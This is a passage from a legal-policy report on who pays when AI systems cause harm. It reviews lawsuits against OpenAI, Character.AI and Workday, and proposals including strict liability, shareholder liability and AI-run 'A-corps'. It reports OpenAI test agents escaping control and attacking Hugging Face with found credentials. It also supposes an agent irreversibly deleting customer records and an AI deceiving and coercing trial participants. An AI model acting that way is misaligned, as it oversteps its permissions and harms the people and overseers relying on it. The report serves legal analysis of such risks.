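| Sam Altman, chief executive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
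| Others | 100 unnamed defendants | None | None | None | Two more OpenAI companies |

The case can include 100 unnamed defendants because California lets plaintiffs sue people or companies they cannot yet identify and add their names later. If documents show that Holdings or an outside contractor ran the tests that led to the attack, Bonta can add it to the case.

Lines, Doe and Florida give different accounts of how Group is related to OpCo. Doe calls Group the "successor" to the earlier for-profit companies and sues OpCo as well. Florida calls OpCo a subsidiary of Group. Lines's lawyers treat the two as one company that changed its name.

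The difference could matter because Lines was injured seven months before 28 October 2025, when, according to Doe, Group was formed. If Group is OpCo under a new name, it is the same legal person and owes whatever OpCo owed. If Group is a new company, it cannot have been careless before it existed, and Lines would have to show that Group took over an older company's liability. A company that buys another's business does not normally take on its liabilities. The usual exceptions are when the buyer agreed to take them on, the two companies merged, the buyer is really the seller continuing under another name, or the sale was a trick to escape creditors.

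California adds an exception for manufacturers. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder after its maker had sold the business and dissolved. The California Supreme Court held the buyer strictly liable because it was still making the same ladders under the same name and the sale had left him unable to sue the original maker. That reasoning would not help Lines if OpCo still exists and can pay. OpenAI could also make the question moot by agreeing which company will pay any judgment.

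### What each company is supposed to have done

None of these plaintiffs introduces the companies as alter egos, the label courts use when they pierce the corporate veil. California defines the Foundation, Group and the unnamed defendants as "together 'OpenAI'". Florida alleges joint conduct: "Collectively, Defendants own, operate, control, produce, design" and sell ChatGPT. Lines and Doe rely on each defendant's own acts. Lines sues those with "the most direct and tangible roles", and Doe's lawyers use almost the same phrase. Florida also alleges a role for each company, often in wording close to that of Lines and Doe, so the agreement among the three complaints is poor evidence of how OpenAI works.

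The best allegation against the Foundation, which Florida and Doe both make, is that it publishes the "Model Specifications", the policies that OpenAI's models must follow. If the Foundation's own staff wrote the rules for how ChatGPT responds to someone in crisis, a court could treat that as running the activity rather than supervising an investment. OpenAI might answer that OpCo's employees wrote the rules and that they were only published under the Foundation's name.

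The case against Global is much weaker. To explain why Global belongs in the suit, Florida alleges only that Global is OpCo's parent and benefits from ChatGPT, which is not enough under *Bestfoods*.

Lines and Doe stress that Holdings profits from the technology it owns. This emphasis makes more sense under California's strict product liability law, which lets courts hold a company liable for a product it neither made nor sold if it profited directly from the sale, played a necessary part in the business and had substantial influence over how the product was made or distributed. Holdings may have had little such influence if it only holds the rights. Suing it also has a practical purpose, because Lines wants a court to order the deletion of models built from his conversations and those of other vulnerable users, and such an order is easier to enforce if it binds the models' owner.

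Suing the Foundation may add less money than its $130bn stake suggests, because a judgment large enough to bankrupt Group would also make the Foundation's shares in Group almost worthless. The parent in the invented case differs because its $5bn would survive the developer's failure.

All three plaintiffs allege that Altman rushed GPT-4o's release in 2024 without proper safety checks. Company officers are liable for wrongs they commit themselves, so this claim doesn't depend on veil-piercing, which would be a poor way to reach Altman because it makes owners pay and he reportedly took no shares in Group. Lines adds a claim of "negligent undertaking", which resembles the rule in section 324A of the *Restatement*. He alleges that Altman took over safety work that belonged to OpenAI's own teams and cut months of testing to days. Lines brings this claim only against Altman, but the same theory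 fits a parent company that takes over its subsidiary's testing, so a ruling on it would be relevant to anyone suing a parent.

### A user OpenAI had already banned

Doe's main claim is negligent entrustment, the rule that can make someone liable for lending a car to a drunk driver. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated her stalker's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that an employee reviewed the account and restored it. In November she reported him to OpenAI. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she alleges it did nothing. Police arrested the man in January 2026.

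If she can prove this, OpenAI was in much the same position as a host that ignores warnings about a dangerous operator. A court would still have to decide whether access to a chatbot is something one person can entrust to another, and whether the man would have stalked her just as badly without it. The best evidence is in his chat logs, which Doe doesn't have. Her lawyers pieced together their account from reports and emails he sent her.

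Doe and Lines both want compensation, punitive damages and court-ordered safety measures, and both ask the court to hold all the defendants jointly and severally liable. On a negligence claim, California law would give Doe only part of that joint liability. Negligent defendants are jointly liable for a victim's financial losses, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and distress. If a jury awarded Doe $1m for lost income and $4m for distress, and put 80% of the fault on the stalker and 20% on OpenAI, OpenAI would be liable for the whole $1m but only $0.8m of the $4m. Doe would have to collect the other $3.2m from the stalker.

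Florida makes a wider range of claims, including unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It wants damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade practices statute. Because all the OpenAI companies have their main offices in San Francisco, Florida must also show that its courts have power over each of them, an obstacle the Californian plaintiffs avoid. OpCo sells subscriptions to Floridians, but Global and Holdings may object that those sales are not theirs.

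### Harm from a model that nobody bought

California's case is unusual because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, which product liability generally doesn't cover. Bonta relies instead on claims that don't require a sale, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares.

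California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He now alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

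The outcome of the nuisance claim is uncertain. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court upheld an order that three companies jointly pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to treat a drug company's marketing of opioids as a nuisance. Courts worry that nuisance law could displace product liability law if it covers goods that have left the seller's hands. That objection is weaker against OpenAI, which was running the agents on its own systems. However, a nuisance is normally a continuing problem, and the attack ended in July, which is presumably why Bonta also describes similar incidents discovered later.

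Bonta wants an injunction, civil penalties and an order that OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers unlawful (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The maximum is $200,000 if each of 80 incidents is one violation, but $2.5bn if OpenAI misled a million Californians about its safeguards and the court counts each person as a violation. Hugging Face would receive none of the penalties and would have to bring its own claim.

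OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Pointing to the same problem at other labs is not a defence in itself, but it might help OpenAI argue that it was as careful as anyone else.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits four days before Bonta's, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of developing systems that the companies cannot control. The nonprofits want an injunction and no damages, so the court would not have to divide any loss among the five companies. They may have trouble showing that they are entitled to sue, because private plaintiffs can use this law only if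 they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight an unlawful practice, but it excluded time spent on the lawsuit itself.

### Google and Character.AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a victim can hold a firm liable for helping to build a chatbot that a separate company sold. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's operator, Character Technologies, as well as the company's two founders and Google.

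Google did not own Character Technologies. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI originated in that work. She also alleged that Google supplied the computing services that ran it. In August 2024 Google hired the founders back and paid a reported $2.7bn in a deal that included a licence to the company's technology. Google said that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app.

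In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the main claims against Google. She found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet the substantial participation test for component suppliers. She also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. The relationship Garcia alleged between the two companies was much closer than the one in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, and she alleged that Google knew about the dangers of this particular technology from its own earlier work.

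At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that Google had supplied or integrated anything. In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so the court will not decide whether Google had done either. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to. Few developers have ties to their customers as close as the ones Garcia alleged, so Conway's ruling may not help many other victims.

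### Workday and the employers who use it

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a firm further down the chain, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. He sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that its software discriminates by race, age and disability.

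American employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to it part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent merely because an employer used one to sort applications. She thought that treating software decisions differently from human ones could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

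Victims usually rely on agency law to make the firm in charge pay. Mobley used it to pursue the agent itself, so he did not have to sue a hundred employers who may not know how the software ranks people. The customer in the invented case could not use the same argument directly, because negligence law has no statutory definition that treats a fine-tuner as an operator.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin thought the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages older people. An advantage of suing the vendor is that one piece of software may have affected applicants to thousands of employers. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers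 make the hiring decisions. Lin could still split the group up if the evidence shows that each employer configured the software differently.

| Case | Latest known stage | What a court has decided | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Complaint filed 16 November 2026 | No known ruling | Whether unsafe internal testing can be a public nuisance |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Complaint filed 1 June 2026 | No known ruling | Whether owning or profiting from a model's seller is enough to bring a company into court |
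| Lines | Complaint filed 1 July 2026 | No known ruling | Whether Group owes damages for harm before the restructuring |
| Doe | Complaint filed 9 April 2026 | No known ruling | Whether a developer must cut off a user it has reason to think dangerous |
| Nonprofits v. five developers | Complaint filed 12 November 2026 | No known ruling | Whether campaign groups can seek an order against a whole industry |
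| *Garcia* | Settlement announced January 2026 | The claims against Google could proceed | Nothing further |
| *Mobley* | Preliminary approval of a group age claim, May 2025 | A software vendor can be an employer's agent | Whether the vendor must pay for biased screening by many employers |

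## Should developers answer for what others do with their models?

In the first lawsuits, plaintiffs are asking judges to apply existing law to AI companies. Several scholars, campaigners and legislators want to change that law, and they disagree most about how much a developer should pay when somebody else uses, alters or misuses its model.

### Strict liability for developers

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage it causes, even if it took every precaution. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* explains that this is because debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. American courts call such activities abnormally dangerous and apply strict liability to them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants the same rule for the most advanced AI.

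*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that developers profit from releasing models while strangers bear much of the risk. Governments can tax a ton of carbon dioxide because they know roughly what harm it does, but nobody can measure the danger that one model adds. Harm from AI is easier to trace after it happens, so Weil would make the developer pay at that point. Courts would not have to decide how a careful laboratory trains a model. Developers would also have a reason to invent new safety methods, whereas a negligence rule requires only established ones.

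Ramakrishnan objects that developers shouldn't have to pay for all the harm from their models, because they don't receive all the benefits. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to steal cryptocurrency. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though its model only taught the novice to program.

Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Each year the service earns the developer $2m, is worth $10m to people who pay nothing for it, and causes $3m of harm even when the developer takes reasonable care. Society gains $9m overall, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1m and switch the service off. Under a negligence rule, the developer would owe nothing and keep the service running.

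Weil responds by proposing a separate subsidy for the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not save this service, because the developer could take the money and still switch off the part that attracts lawsuits. The subsidy would have to require the developer to answer medical questions, and he doubts that any legislature could manage thousands of such payments.

If the harm in the example is $15m instead, the service has a net cost to society of $3m a year, but a developer that runs it carefully may still owe nothing under negligence. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that a developer can be negligent in its precautions but not in deciding to release a model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no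 AI developer that had defended itself by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but a drug too harmful for anyone is a much easier case than a model that helps most of its users.

Courts would struggle to adopt Weil's rule without legislation. They have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and the latest *Restatement* excludes activities in common use. A legislature can override both limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would override them for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would make developers strictly liable if such a system killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1bn of property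 damage, in one event or over twelve months. It would exempt deployers, distributors and infrastructure providers, and void contracts that force others to reimburse the developer.

The best argument for the bill is that victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect when the records are inside the laboratory. The bill also largely avoids the problem of defining dangerous abilities, which Ramakrishnan raises. A court can count deaths, even if it might struggle to decide whether finding flaws in computer code is abnormally dangerous. His objection about benefits still applies, because a model that finds such flaws may prevent more attacks than it enables.

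### Catastrophes and near misses

A company cannot pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns. Weil would therefore use punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe could have happened.

In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2bn, so each of the 100 would receive $20m in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that legislators could limit such windfalls by directing part of the money to an AI safety fund.

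Under this calculation, the developer pays for the full risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the injuries in the trial had a 10% chance of happening, the developer expected to pay only $200m in punitive damages for creating a $2bn risk. The award would have to be $20bn to make up for this, and that might bankrupt the developer too. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly when near misses are unlikely.

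American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The US Supreme Court has also limited the size of awards, saying in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. Weil's example requires an award of 200 times the loss. A state could drop its own requirement of recklessness, but it could not override the constitutional limit.

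Ramakrishnan thinks the danger of bankruptcy is a reason to prefer negligence liability. He imagines a developer that has $5bn, could cause $200bn of harm, and can choose among three safety programmes. The table gives the cost of each programme, including the yearly risk to the developer and to society.

| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Price plus expected harm to society | Price plus expected loss to a strictly liable developer |
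|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, though the comprehensive one is best for society. A negligence rule would do better if courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer could avoid all liability by spending $50m. If courts required the comprehensive programme, avoiding liability would cost $200m, and the developer would find it cheaper to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. In this example, a negligence rule therefore improves on strict liability only if courts require less than the ideal amount of care.

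### Liability that follows control

Other proposals would hold responsible whichever firm controlled the risk, regardless of its place in the supply chain. This fits the idea that people should answer for what they could have prevented. The main difficulty is proving who controlled the risk, because several firms' choices shape the agent's behaviour.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose using an AI agent's design as evidence of human fault. The goals the agent pursued would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety features for care. A court would then draw a graph linking each feature, and each AI system involved, to the people and companies responsible for it.

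In the invented case, suppose the fine-tuner rewarded the model for finishing jobs quickly, and the agent's log includes a prediction that the deletion could not be undone. The system could then recognise the danger, so somebody could have made it stop and ask, although the log does not prove that any human foresaw the loss. If the developer supplied a setting that made the agent stop and ask, and the operator turned it off, the operator bears most of the fault. If the fine-tuning disabled the setting without anyone noticing, the fine-tuner bears more of it.

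The graph can show what each firm contributed, but not how much responsibility each should bear. A jury would still have to decide whether the fine-tuner's share is, say, 30% or 50%. The method also gives companies a reason to keep fewer records. Ramakrishnan makes the broader point that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

He proposes a "malfunction doctrine" in negligence law so that victims would depend less on internal records. If a model did something that would plainly be a serious wrong if a human did it, such as stealing, the jury could infer that the developer had been careless. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care.

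Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that a malfunction test in strict product liability could become a "perfection tax". If a developer programs its agent never to delete backups, any deletion counts as a malfunction, but the same deletion might not count as one for a rival that never tried to prevent it. This objection applies less to Ramakrishnan's version because a developer that took reasonable care can still win.

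Mukherjee and Chang mention a Roman precedent for linking liability to control. Slaves could not legally own property, but a master could give one a fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with. If the slave made a deal on the master's orders, the master owed the whole debt. If the slave was simply managing the fund, the master owed only up to its value. The creditor of a slave who traded independently was in much the same position as the customer facing a developer with $1m. Control-based liability has the same weakness as the rules for parent companies, since a firm can reduce its liability by leaving decisions to someone poorer.

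### Claiming control when selling and denying it in court

An AI company may advertise that its safeguards keep agents under control, while its contracts make customers responsible for whatever the agents do. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* warns that people who accept such terms may unknowingly take on legal risks and limit their access to a fair hearing.

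Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks the tools to address the developer's role in an agent's transactions. The developer has shaped how the agent interprets instructions, even though the user appears to be the only one giving them. Mukherjee and Chang, borrowing the language of company law, want courts to "pierce the veil of autonomy".

A court that took the comparison literally could adapt both parts of the American veil-piercing test. It would first ask whether the developer kept real control over the agent, for instance by updating it, monitoring it and deciding which actions needed approval. It would then ask whether it was unjust to let the developer rely on its disclaimer after promising customers that it controlled the agent.

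An AI agent differs from a subsidiary because it owes no debts that a court could make someone else pay, so the victim must still show why the developer itself is liable. California's AB 316 already prevents defendants from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, and a disclaimer does not bind someone who never signed it. Comparing agents to subsidiaries can still help courts decide what evidence to examine. Under *Vedanta*, a parent company's public claims to supervise a subsidiary can help create a duty of care, and a court could treat a developer's claims about its agents similarly.

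Developers can fairly object that advertising is a poor guide to what engineers can control, and that companies would respond by saying less about safety. But a court could treat advertising claims as only one piece of evidence and give more weight to who could change the agent's permissions. Even if the customer in the invented case won this argument, it would collect only the developer's $1m.

### Protecting developers

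Some people in the AI industry want liability to fall on the firms that apply a model. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur whom Ramakrishnan quotes, would limit it to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs". The best argument for this is that those firms know what they are using the model for. A developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and it may be unable to insure against risks it can't foresee.

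The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the developers' AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model's test results and the main instructions governing its behaviour, and tell professionals about known failures. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or failed to keep the documents up to date. The professional would remain responsible for using the system competently.

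Disclosure may not be enough for a professional to prevent the harm. A doctor who reads that a model gives the wrong dose in one case in 10,000 still doesn't know which case, and only the developer can retrain the model. One reply is that published test results let doctors compare models and choose a safer one, which puts commercial pressure on developers. This argument is stronger for a hospital with specialist staff than for a doctor working alone.

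Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law for AI and that differing state rules would hurt smaller developers. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) responds that blocking state rules without a replacement would leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's point about differing rules is a better argument for a single national standard than for immunity.

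### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying safety rules to large AI developers as companies, instead of basing the rules on each model's features. The rules could cover companies that spend above a threshold on AI research, perhaps $1bn a year. A regulator could then examine how a company protects its model weights and uses unreleased models internally, practices that product liability largely misses.

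Their approach also does not rely on the amount of computing power used in training, which becomes a worse measure of danger as training methods improve. But it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by copying a larger company's work. A legislature could cover such cases by keeping a separate rule for models with proven dangerous abilities, though that would bring back some of the problems of regulating individual models. The legislature would also have to count spending across a corporate group, as SB 53 already does with revenue.

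Weil doubts that regulators can keep up, because they know less than the laboratories and are better at enforcing established practices than at encouraging new ones. Ramakrishnan, who wants regulation alongside negligence law, replies in effect that damages alone give developers a reason not to look for problems, whereas a regulator or neutral expert can require them to investigate. These arguments are compatible, since a regulator could demand tests while liability encouraged developers to go beyond them.

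Petrin suggests a related change in liability law. Courts would ask whether a company as a whole met an objective standard of care, without first having to find that a particular employee was careless. This would help when hundreds of small decisions produced a dangerous model. But his proposal covers a single company, so it would not by itself make a parent company liable for harm its subsidiary causes.

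### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991 that if a company cannot pay the victims of its torts, its shareholders should owe the rest in proportion to their shares. Shareholders would still have limited liability toward banks and others who lent to the company by contract.

Making each shareholder owe only a proportionate share of the damages answers two of Easterbrook and Fischel's arguments for limited liability. Rich shareholders would not have to worry about paying what poor ones owed, and the value of a share would not depend on who else owned the company. To stop investors from selling just before a lawsuit, the proposal would hold liable whoever owned the shares when the claims were made or when managers first learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first.

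Suppose a judgment against OpenAI Group exceeded its assets by $10bn. Microsoft would owe about $2.7bn and the OpenAI Foundation $2.6bn, in proportion to the stakes they held after the 2025 restructuring. Microsoft could pay, but the Foundation might not be able to, because its shares in OpenAI Group would by then be worthless.

Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, objected in 1992 that shares in risky companies would end up with investors whom courts could not easily reach, such as those holding their wealth abroad. This problem is serious for companies with thousands of shareholders but much less so for a subsidiary with one large parent. California's history gives the proposal some support, since the state made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931. The economist Mark Weinstein found no clear effect on share prices when that rule ended.

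### The $40m under each proposal

The table shows how each proposal would apply to the customer's lost records if that proposal were the only source of compensation, nobody had insurance, and the developer were at fault where the rule requires fault. As before, the loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a $100,000 precaution would prevent it. The developer or its parent could arrange that precaution by requiring every licensee to keep backups that the agent can't reach.

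| Rule | Who pays the customer | Unpaid loss | Who would buy the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the developer | Developer, $1m | $39m | Nobody |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Nobody, because the loss is below $1bn | $40m | Nobody, for this loss alone |
| Control-based, if the operator had control | Operator, $0.5m | $39.5m | Nobody |
| Control-based, if the parent had control | Parent, $40m | $0 | Parent |
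| Operator liable, developer protected | Operator, $0.5m | $39.5m | Nobody |
| Regulation of the developing company | Nobody | $40m | Developer or parent, if the regulator requires it |
| Proportionate shareholder liability | Developer, $1m; parent, $39m | $0 | Parent |

Punitive damages would change nothing in the first row, because the developer already loses everything it has. Strict liability leads to the precaution only if someone with more than $10m must pay, so Weil's proposal needs to be combined with compulsory insurance or a rule that makes the parent company liable.

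The RISE Act would not apply because the operator is not a licensed professional, but a broader safe harbour would produce the result in the fifth row. Shareholder liability works well here because the parent owns the developer outright. If outside investors held a fifth of the shares, the parent would owe $31.2m and the investors $7.8m. The parent would still buy the precaution, since the parent's expected yearly cost would be above $300,000.

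The bill's $1bn threshold also applies to total harm over twelve months, so 25 losses of $40m from the same model in that period would make the developer strictly liable for all of them. After 24 such losses, the developer would owe nothing under the bill, though the customers could still sue for negligence.

### Open weights and removed safeguards

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot later cut off a careless operator or repair the copies, so its main safety decision is whether to publish. This strengthens Weil's argument for strict liability, because strict liability makes the developer consider the harm before publishing. It also strengthens Ramakrishnan's objection, because independent researchers and small firms benefit from open models without paying for them.

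If 1,000 operators each faced the 1% risk in the invented case, the expected harm would be $400m a year. A solvent developer that earned nothing from free copies would stop publishing rather than accept strict liability for all of that harm. The Future of Life Institute's narrower bill would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later version of the model, for five years after release. A terrorist attack within that period could lead to a claim, but a later one could not, even if the model was still just as dangerous.

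Weil notes that no liability rule can cover some effects of open release. If a terrorist group used a modified version of Meta's Llama to build a biological weapon, Meta might be liable. But if Chinese laboratories learned from Llama, and their competition led OpenAI to release an unsafe model, no court would make Meta pay. He thinks open models may therefore need some direct regulation.

A similar question arises when another organization fine-tunes a developer's model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that licenses a model and carelessly trains it to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the university should be liable if a patient is misdiagnosed, but the developer should be liable only if it had reason to expect carelessness.

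The incentives in the invented case support keeping the fine-tuner liable, even if the developer is liable too. Suppose the fine-tuner could spend $20,000 a year to compare the model before and after training, notice that it had stopped asking for permission, and fix the problem. With $3m at stake and a 1% risk, the fine-tuner's expected liability is $30,000, so it would pay for the test. If the law exempted the fine-tuner, it would lose this financial reason to test. The developer could make testing a condition of the licence, but it would then have to check that every licensee complied.

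### Careless operators

A small operator may also be able to prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Suppose it could have an employee approve every deletion for $2,000 a year. Its expected liability of only $5,000 would still justify that expense. A rule that made the developer pay for everything would remove this incentive, and customers sure of full compensation would have less reason to ask, before hiring the operator, whether an employee approves deletions.

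The developer might still be better placed to solve the problem if it could do so for everyone at once. If 5,000 operators each spent $2,000 a year, the total would be $10m a year. A developer that could block unapproved deletions in the model's standard software for $3m should do that instead.

Joint and several liability preserves more of the operator's incentive than an exemption does. A developer or host that paid the customer $40m could claim contribution from the operator, which would still expect to lose its $0.5m. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, victims of a catastrophe could sue a deployer for ordinary negligence, but they would have no reason to if the developer had already paid them in full.

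## Would registration, capital and insurance rules ensure that someone can pay?

An operator with $0.5m cannot pay most of a $40m judgment. To address this before any accident happens, legislators could require AI agents to act only through a registered company, or require someone to hold money or insurance for the harm the agents may cause.

### The A-corp, step by step

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity for AI agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it would be a separate legal person. If the operator in the invented case used one, it would work as follows:

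1. The operator enters the A-corp in a public registry and discloses its human owners. A change of owner takes effect only once the registry records it.
2. The operator gives one AI agent, the manager, a master key. Whoever holds this secret code can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
3. The manager issues each copy a token with narrower powers. One copy might be able to edit the customer's files, and another to buy software for up to $100. The manager can cancel a token at any time.
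4. Each copy presents its token when it acts. The customer's database checks the token against the registry and refuses any command it doesn't cover.
5. The law treats every act done with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted far outside the job, but an A-corp could not argue this about a copy.
6. The owners have limited liability if the A-corp cannot pay a judgment.

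The registry would give the customer thin identity by connecting the copy that deleted the records to a company and its owners. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would also produce thick identity. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. If a court took money from the A-corp, its manager could do less, so the manager would have a reason to share the master key only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

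This might work for an A-corp with a lot to lose. But an A-corp can be judgment-proof like any other company. If it held only $0.5m, its manager would have no more reason than the operator to spend $100,000 a year on backups.

The proposal's rule about credentials also leaves a gap, because an act without the A-corp's certificate is legally not the A-corp's act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials they had found. If an A-corp's copy used a stolen password to get into a database, the victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence claims against the humans involved.

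Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A lender can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but that does not protect people who never chose to deal with one, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to check agents' credentials. One penalty they suggest is joint liability for a business that fails to check. This could be the most valuable part of the scheme for victims, because a bank or host that skipped the check may well be able to pay.

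### Many small A-corps

An owner could create many A-corps and put very little money in each. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each one costs money, and that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. They also expect courts to pierce the veil when an A-corp has too little capital.

An operator could avoid paying for harm with as few as ten companies, the number William Carlton allegedly had. Suppose the operator has ten customers, each with an independent 1% yearly risk of a $40m loss. If it serves them all through one company holding $500,000, its expected loss is about $48,000 a year. If it splits the same money among ten A-corps, one for each customer, its expected loss falls to $5,000. An ordinary limited liability company in Wyoming costs about $100 to register and at least $60 a year to keep, so ten A-corps would cost less than $2,000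 in the first year and save about $43,000. A yearly charge of roughly $5,000 on each extra company would remove the advantage, but that is far more than states usually charge. Having to fund each A-corp would deter the operator only if the law, or someone dealing with the A-corp, required a minimum amount.

Veil-piercing is a weak backstop. American courts rarely pierce the veil for thin capital alone, and A-corps would give victims fewer of the other usual grounds. Software can keep ten sets of accounts separate and file every record on time. An owner who leaves all the decisions to an AI can also deny having dominated the company. Arbel and colleagues want judges to develop the rules on owners' responsibility "aggressively", which would require judges to go well beyond what they do now. They also say they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

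The law professor Lynn LoPucki was much more pessimistic about companies run by software. Shawn Bayern had described how to create one under existing American law. A human founds a limited liability company, writes into its operating agreement that it will follow a program's decisions, and then leaves. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that such companies would prosper first in crime and other antisocial business, where having no human controller helps most. Police cannot arrest a program, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration to another state or country, and governments compete for these registrations.

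Requiring an A-corp to have a named human owner partly answers LoPucki's objection, but that owner could be a stand-in with no money. In March 2025 the US Treasury also exempted American companies from a federal rule that would have made them report their real owners. LoPucki's point about competition between governments is harder to answer, because if one country demands ownership records and capital, an operator can look for another that doesn't.

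### Argentina's bill

Argentina may become such a country. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. The bill would allow "automated companies", which the press often calls non-human corporations. AI agents could run these companies entirely. Human shareholders would be optional, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*.

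Arbel, Goldstein and Salib assess the bill in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would also have to use its own assets to pay for harm its agents cause. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approve of this liability rule but say the bill lacks the registry, digital keys and ownership disclosure that a victim would need to find the right company.

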